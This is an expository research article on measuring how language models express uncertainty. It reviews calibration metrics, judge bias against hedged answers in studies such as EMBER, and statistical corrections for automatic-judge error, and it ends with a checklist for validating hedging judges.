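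- **Known to correct:** the share of known facts that the model states correctly.
- **Unknown to uncertain:** the share of unknown facts that it marks as uncertain.
- **Expression accuracy:** the share of all facts that are either known and correct or unknown and marked as uncertain.

The ten models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were told to express uncertainty wherever they were unsure. In long answers, they stated 79% to 96% of known facts correctly but marked at most 6% of unknown facts as uncertain.

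Training Llama 3 8B on long answers raised the second figure from 1.1% to 40.7% but lowered the share of known facts stated correctly from 81.6% to 57.6%. Expression accuracy barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%, so publishing it alone would have hidden a large change in behaviour. After training on short questions, the model marked 38.6% of unknown facts as uncertain in short answers but only 13.4% in long ones. A model that hedges well on a short-answer test may therefore not do so in long responses.

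Two annotators checked GPT-4o's labels on 100 samples and found agreement of 95% for long answers and 93% for short ones. Most of the errors involved partly correct lists and long numbers. This agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o recognises hedges, because the untrained models rarely hedged in long answers, and only about 1% of facts in the open models' answers were expressed with uncertainty. If the annotators checked 100 random facts from those answers, a judge that missed every hedge could agree with them 99% of the time.

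UNCLE also gives the same label to every expression of uncertainty, from a light hedge to a refusal, so it can't test whether a hedge has the right strength.

### Consistency and knowledge

UNCLE and cMFG can reward opposite behaviour from the same model. Suppose the correct year for Verlin's prize is 1989, and the model answers 1987 all five times. UNCLE classifies the fact as unknown and rewards hedging, while cMFG penalises hedging because the model's answers are consistent. If the model instead answers 1989 once and 1987 four times, UNCLE classifies the fact as known and rewards a firm "1989", but cMFG rewards a strong hedge on that answer because the model gave it only once.

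Neither test measures knowledge directly, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer, and one correct answer out of five may be a lucky guess, especially if there are few plausible options.

### Sampling settings

The confidence estimate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model's output is sampled. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives two one-word answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at temperature 2 they become 55% and 45%. An unhedged statement of the first answer would score 0.60, 0.69 or 0.55 depending on the temperature, even with the same wording and the same trained model.

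In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and left the effect of other settings to future research. They also collected the comparison answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable responses instead of sampling at random, so an answer's share of these responses may not match how often the model would give it in ordinary use. Eikema and colleagues drew random samples to avoid this kind of distortion.

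Even with suitable settings, 20 samples give only a rough estimate of the model's confidence. If the true confidence is 0.6, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.09, so an answer whose wording matches the true confidence exactly would score about 0.91 on average. More samples would reduce the error but cost more. Eikema and colleagues paid about $25 to have GPT-5 judge one model on roughly 1,000 questions with 20 samples each.

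### Differences between readers

A single decisiveness rating can hide differences in how readers interpret the same hedge. Suppose one reader takes "I think" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%. If the model's confidence is 75%, a judge that uses the readers' average gives the answer a perfect score, even though each reader's interpretation is off by 15 percentage points.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead represents a hedge as a distribution of the confidence readers perceive in it, so two hedges with the same average can still differ in how much readers agree about them. But the accuracy of the distribution depends on human ratings, and most phrases have few.

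### Faithful but wrong

A high faithfulness score doesn't mean a model's answers are likely to be true. After training, Eikema and colleagues' OLMo 2 13B had a cMFG of 0.78 on PopQA and 0.77 on TriviaQA, but it answered only 21.9% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 65.7% of TriviaQA questions.

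## How well do automatic judges handle hedged answers?

Evaluators often use one automatic judge to decide whether an answer is correct, whether the model answered, and whether its hedging was appropriate. Suppose someone asks a model when Ada Verlin, the invented chemist, won the Hartmann Prize, and it replies, "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1987." The judge needs different information for each decision.

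| Job | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| Is the claim correct? | The reference answer, 1989 |
| Did the model answer? | A rule for replies that express doubt and still name a year |
| Was the hedge appropriate? | A standard for hedging, and evidence such as the model's repeated answers or readers' reactions |

The evaluator can write a reference answer in advance only for the first job. Published grading rules differ on the second, and the reply contains none of the evidence for the third.

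Some judges still have to combine the jobs in a single label. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used GPT-4o to label English and Arabic answers as hallucinated or not. The instructions always count "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "it depends" as correct, but don't cover cases where "I am not sure" comes before a wrong year. An expert independently labelled 180 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.82). Overall agreement is good, but the study gives no separate figure for hedged answers, where the instructions are least clear.

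### EMBER: the same answer with and without a hedge

An evaluator can test whether hedges affect a judge's verdicts by adding a hedge without changing the claim. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* with an evaluation set they built called EMBER, which has 2,000 question-answering items and 823 pairs of responses to instructions.

Each question-answering item contains a question, a reference answer, and an answer from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot that people had already labelled correct or incorrect. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" and once with an expression of certainty such as "I am confident", and people checked the rewrites. The automatic judges received the reference answer and marked each version correct or incorrect.

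The table shows the results for GPT-4's answers, 844 of which were correct and 156 incorrect.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | Correct answers accepted: hedged | Incorrect answers rejected: plain | Incorrect answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
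| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Most of the judges were stricter with hedged answers, right or wrong. Llama-3-8B caught many more errors when the answer was hedged, but only because it rejected hedged answers in general. Expressions of certainty had much less effect, lowering acceptance of GPT-4's correct answers by at most 4.9 points.

These errors can change a model's score considerably. GPT-4 was right on 84.4% of the questions. With GPT-4o as the judge, its measured accuracy would be about 81% for the plain answers and 64% for the hedged ones. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, it would be about 88% for the plain answers and 42% for the hedged ones.

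Lee and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less affected by such wording. This holds for the two Llama models, but GPT-4o was much more affected than Llama-3-70B or GPT-4-turbo. The effect also depends on the answers being judged. GPT-4o's acceptance of the Bing chatbot's correct answers fell by only 6.6 points, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

Part of the drop may come from the choice of hedges. EMBER uses the 20 that language models produced most often in an earlier study. About 10% of the hedged versions contain "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and 4% contain "I don't know". A judge that rejects such an answer may be treating it as a refusal. Another 7% use "seems unlikely", which can cast doubt on the claim itself. EMBER's judges could choose only "correct" or "incorrect", so the results can't separate these explanations.

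Hedging affected people's accuracy much less than GPT-4o's on the same task. Nine people, three for each version, judged 100 of the items. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of one judgement in 300. Over the whole set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 80%. The human sample is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's is unlikely. These people had the reference answer, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that crowd workers miss more errors in assertive text.

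### Choosing between two answers

The 823 pairs in EMBER each contain one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o chose the correct response in 93.3% of pairs when neither was hedged and 88.3% when only the correct one was. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8% between the same conditions, slightly worse than guessing.

Hedges can also reverse a comparison between models. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare responses from a stronger GPT model with those from a weaker one. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its responses. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since both responses could be correct and a reader might well prefer a correct answer without a needless hedge. But the added hedges gave the judge no new information about which response was right.

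Lee and colleagues tried adding a warning to the judges' instructions that expressions of certainty or doubt might be misleading. They also tried instructing the judges to reason before giving a verdict. Both changes helped, but neither solved the problem.

### Tests since 2024

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026), a paper from a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, found a much smaller effect on single answers. It used 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English. For each question in each language, Datta and Baitalik wrote a correct and an incorrect answer, each in a plain and a hedged version, making 5,120 items in total. The judge was GPT-4o-mini.

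In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 95% of the plain correct answers and 60% of the hedged ones. Each figure is based on only 20 answers, and some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous, so the gap may not reflect a bias against hedging. After Datta and Baitalik rewrote the sentence templates, the judge accepted 99.8% of the plain correct answers and 99.9% of the hedged ones in the full test.

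The judge still had a strong preference when it compared two answers:

| Pair | Plain answer preferred | Hedged answer preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged and correct, plain and incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge was supposed to choose the more correct answer and could declare a tie. It declared ties for most pairs of incorrect answers but almost never for pairs of correct ones. It used the hedge to choose between equally correct answers, but hardly ever let it outweigh correctness. Having the judge grade answers one at a time is therefore better for an evaluator who only needs to know whether short answers are correct.

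The contrast with EMBER probably has several causes. Datta and Baitalik used easy questions, uniform sentences and mild hedges such as "I think" and "probably". GPT-4o-mini made almost no errors when comparing such answers with the reference, so the hedges had little chance to affect its judgments. GPT-4o-mini is also a 2024 model, so the study doesn't show how newer judges behave.

Judges have improved in some other respects, including consistency. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places, whereas earlier judges often did. The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. These cost far less to run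 than the language models but were more biased. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

Hedging was not among the biases they tested. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertive wording among 12 biases and reports that strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), remain highly susceptible to several of them. None of these studies measures how a 2026 judge treats hedged answers, so an evaluator who uses one should test how it treats them.

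### When graders disagree about whether a model answered

For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues looked for responses that the original SimpleQA grader graded inconsistently. They collected answers from several models and graded each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the grader's output very random. They then read the responses whose grades varied most.

Some of the disagreements were about correctness, for example when a number was approximately right or a correct answer included extra information. Others were about whether the model had attempted the question:

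- **Information that supposedly can't be found.** One question asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. The model replied that it couldn't find him in the major football databases and suggested that he might have played at a lower level.
- **Soft refusals and hedges.** Another asked how many years the character Burt had worked in his department in the series *Severance*. The reference answer is seven. The model replied that the series gives no exact number but makes clear that he had been there a very long time.

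Haas and colleagues lengthened the grading instructions from 963 to 1,124 words. Under the new version, the grader should consider only the part of a response that directly answers the question. If a response mentions several candidate answers, the grader judges the one it settles on. If it doesn't settle on one, it counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. The instructions also include more examples of ways to avoid a question.

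The new rules should make grading more consistent, but they group quite different replies together. The *Severance* reply would probably count as not attempted. If the series does give the number, a model that wrongly denies this would get the same grade as one that admits it doesn't know. Haas and colleagues also don't report how closely the grades produced under either set of instructions match human grades, so we can't tell how much grading accuracy improved.

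Repeated grading is useful for finding unclear cases, but it can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from seven open models. If the correlation between verdicts on the same item is ρ, then n verdicts carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

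independent ones. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. If a judge always rejects answers containing "I'm not sure", taking a majority vote of its verdicts won't help.

### Judge errors in comparisons of uncertainty methods

Researchers also use automatic judges to compare ways of measuring a model's confidence, such as stated percentages and the consistency of repeated answers. They usually score each method by its AUC, which measures how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones, so they first need to know which answers are right.

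Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, studied what happens when a judge makes that decision. They compared seven confidence methods using human labels and automatic judges ranging from simple word matching to GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the methods that ranked best and worst under human labels for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. The F1 score measures how well each judge's labels matched the human ones.

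| Who judged the answers | AUC of the best method | AUC of the worst method |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Judges with F1 above 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Judges with F1 between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Judges with F1 below 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The gap between the two methods shrank from 0.23 with human labels to 0.05 with the weakest judges. The judges' labelling errors tended to hurt the best methods most, because those methods had separated right answers from wrong ones well. Judges with similar F1 scores could still rank the methods differently, depending on which answers they mislabelled.

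Ilia and Aziz also reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automatic judges, but only 14 of the 61 had checked them against human judgments. Their own experiments used short answers from four small models, with about 100 human-labelled answers for each combination of model and question set, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

In these experiments, the confidence scores were separate from the answers that the judges read. A hedge is part of the answer, so it can influence the judge and cause a more misleading error. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whether or not it hedges, so its hedges give no information about whether an answer is right. With the error rates from EMBER, GPT-4o would mark about 78% of the plain answers and 61% of the hedged ones as right. The hedges would then seem to warn readers about errors, although the judge caused the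 whole difference.

### Correcting a judge's rate with human labels

If people label a sample of the responses, researchers can estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and adjust its overall rate. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of faulty responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes. If the true fault rate is θ, the judge will flag a share p of the responses:

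p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, originally used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automatic judges.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92 and flags 20% of responses. The corrected rate of faulty responses is (0.20 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.77, or about 15.6%. Among 1,000 responses, 156 would be faulty, and the judge would flag about 132 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 68 of the other 844, for a total of 200.

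The corrected rate is only as reliable as the human sample. If people had labelled 100 faulty and 100 sound responses, the 95% interval for specificity would run from about 0.87 to 0.97. That uncertainty alone means the true rate could be between about 9% and 21%. Specificity matters most here because most responses are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

The correction also applies only to the overall rate and doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. When Zhang and Martinez added human labels for 10% of their items, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points for judges that did better than chance, but the labels did not improve the classification of the remaining items. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement in the rate, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items to have the same proportions of correct and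 incorrect responses as the full set.

### When the correction makes a comparison worse

The formula works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the human-labelled sample and in the responses being scored. This assumption fails if the judge treats hedged and plain answers differently and the tested models hedge to different degrees.

EMBER's figures for GPT-4o illustrate the problem. Two hypothetical models, one that never hedges and one that always does, both give wrong answers 15.6% of the time, the error rate of the GPT-4 answers in EMBER. The evaluator measures the judge's errors on plain answers only and applies the same correction to both models.

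| | Model that never hedges | Model that always hedges |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Rate flagged by the judge | 19.0% | 36.0% |
| Corrected using plain answers | 15.6% | 38.4% |
| Corrected using the model's own answers | 15.6% | 15.6% |

The correction increases the false gap between the models from 17 to almost 23 points. The last row is exact only because the example uses the same answers to measure the judge's errors and to test the correction. With a separate human-labelled sample, it would be approximate.

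Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that whenever evaluators use one correction for several models, any difference in the judge's error rates between those models affects the comparison. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies that difference, especially when the judge is weak.

Fiedler also found a real example, using biology questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but 12.7 points less accurate according to the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. A shared correction increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so an evaluator would have been confident that the wrong model was better.

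Correcting each model separately avoided that false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful, from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. A method called PPI++ did better. It estimates each model's accuracy from a human-labelled sample of its answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine that estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. When a judge is this inaccurate, an evaluator may be better off paying for more human labels and making a weaker claim.

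### A minimum validation for a hedging judge

These results suggest six checks before anyone relies on a judge to score hedged answers:

1. **Separate the questions.** People and the judge should each decide whether the claim is correct without its hedge, whether the response gives an answer, and how certain it sounds. The evaluator can then compare the certainty rating with the chosen standard for hedging.

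2. **Write rules for the difficult cases.** The instructions should cover wrong answers with a hedge, lists of candidates, and claims that no information exists. In Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, repeatedly revising the labelling guidelines raised agreement between models and people by 0.1 to 0.5 points of kappa on six tasks. Those tasks came from management research, but unclear rules are likely to cause similar problems here.

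3. **Include enough hedged answers.** Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc find that 100 to 200 texts are usually enough to assess a model's labels. But a random sample of that size may contain almost no hedges. A better sample would have about 100 responses in each of four groups: plain and correct, plain and incorrect, hedged and correct, and hedged and incorrect. It should also include non-answers. Even 100 per group is barely enough to detect a fall in acceptance from 90% to 80%.

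4. **Use suitable people.** At least two knowledgeable annotators should label correctness independently. Ratings of certainty should come from several ordinary readers, because the hedges are meant for them. The evaluator should keep the spread of these ratings as well as the average.

5. **Test matched versions.** The judge should grade the same answers with and without hedges, and the evaluator should count how many verdicts change. Hedges that resemble refusals need a separate count. Some verdicts will change by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues also send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition. If none of 200 verdicts changes, the true rate of change is probably below about 1.5%.

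6. **Report errors for each model and wording.** Sensitivity and specificity need confidence intervals, and an evaluator should not use one correction for several models without checking that the judge treats them alike. The checks need repeating when the judge, its instructions or the tested models change. Companies also retire their models, so evaluators should keep the human labels to test a replacement judge.
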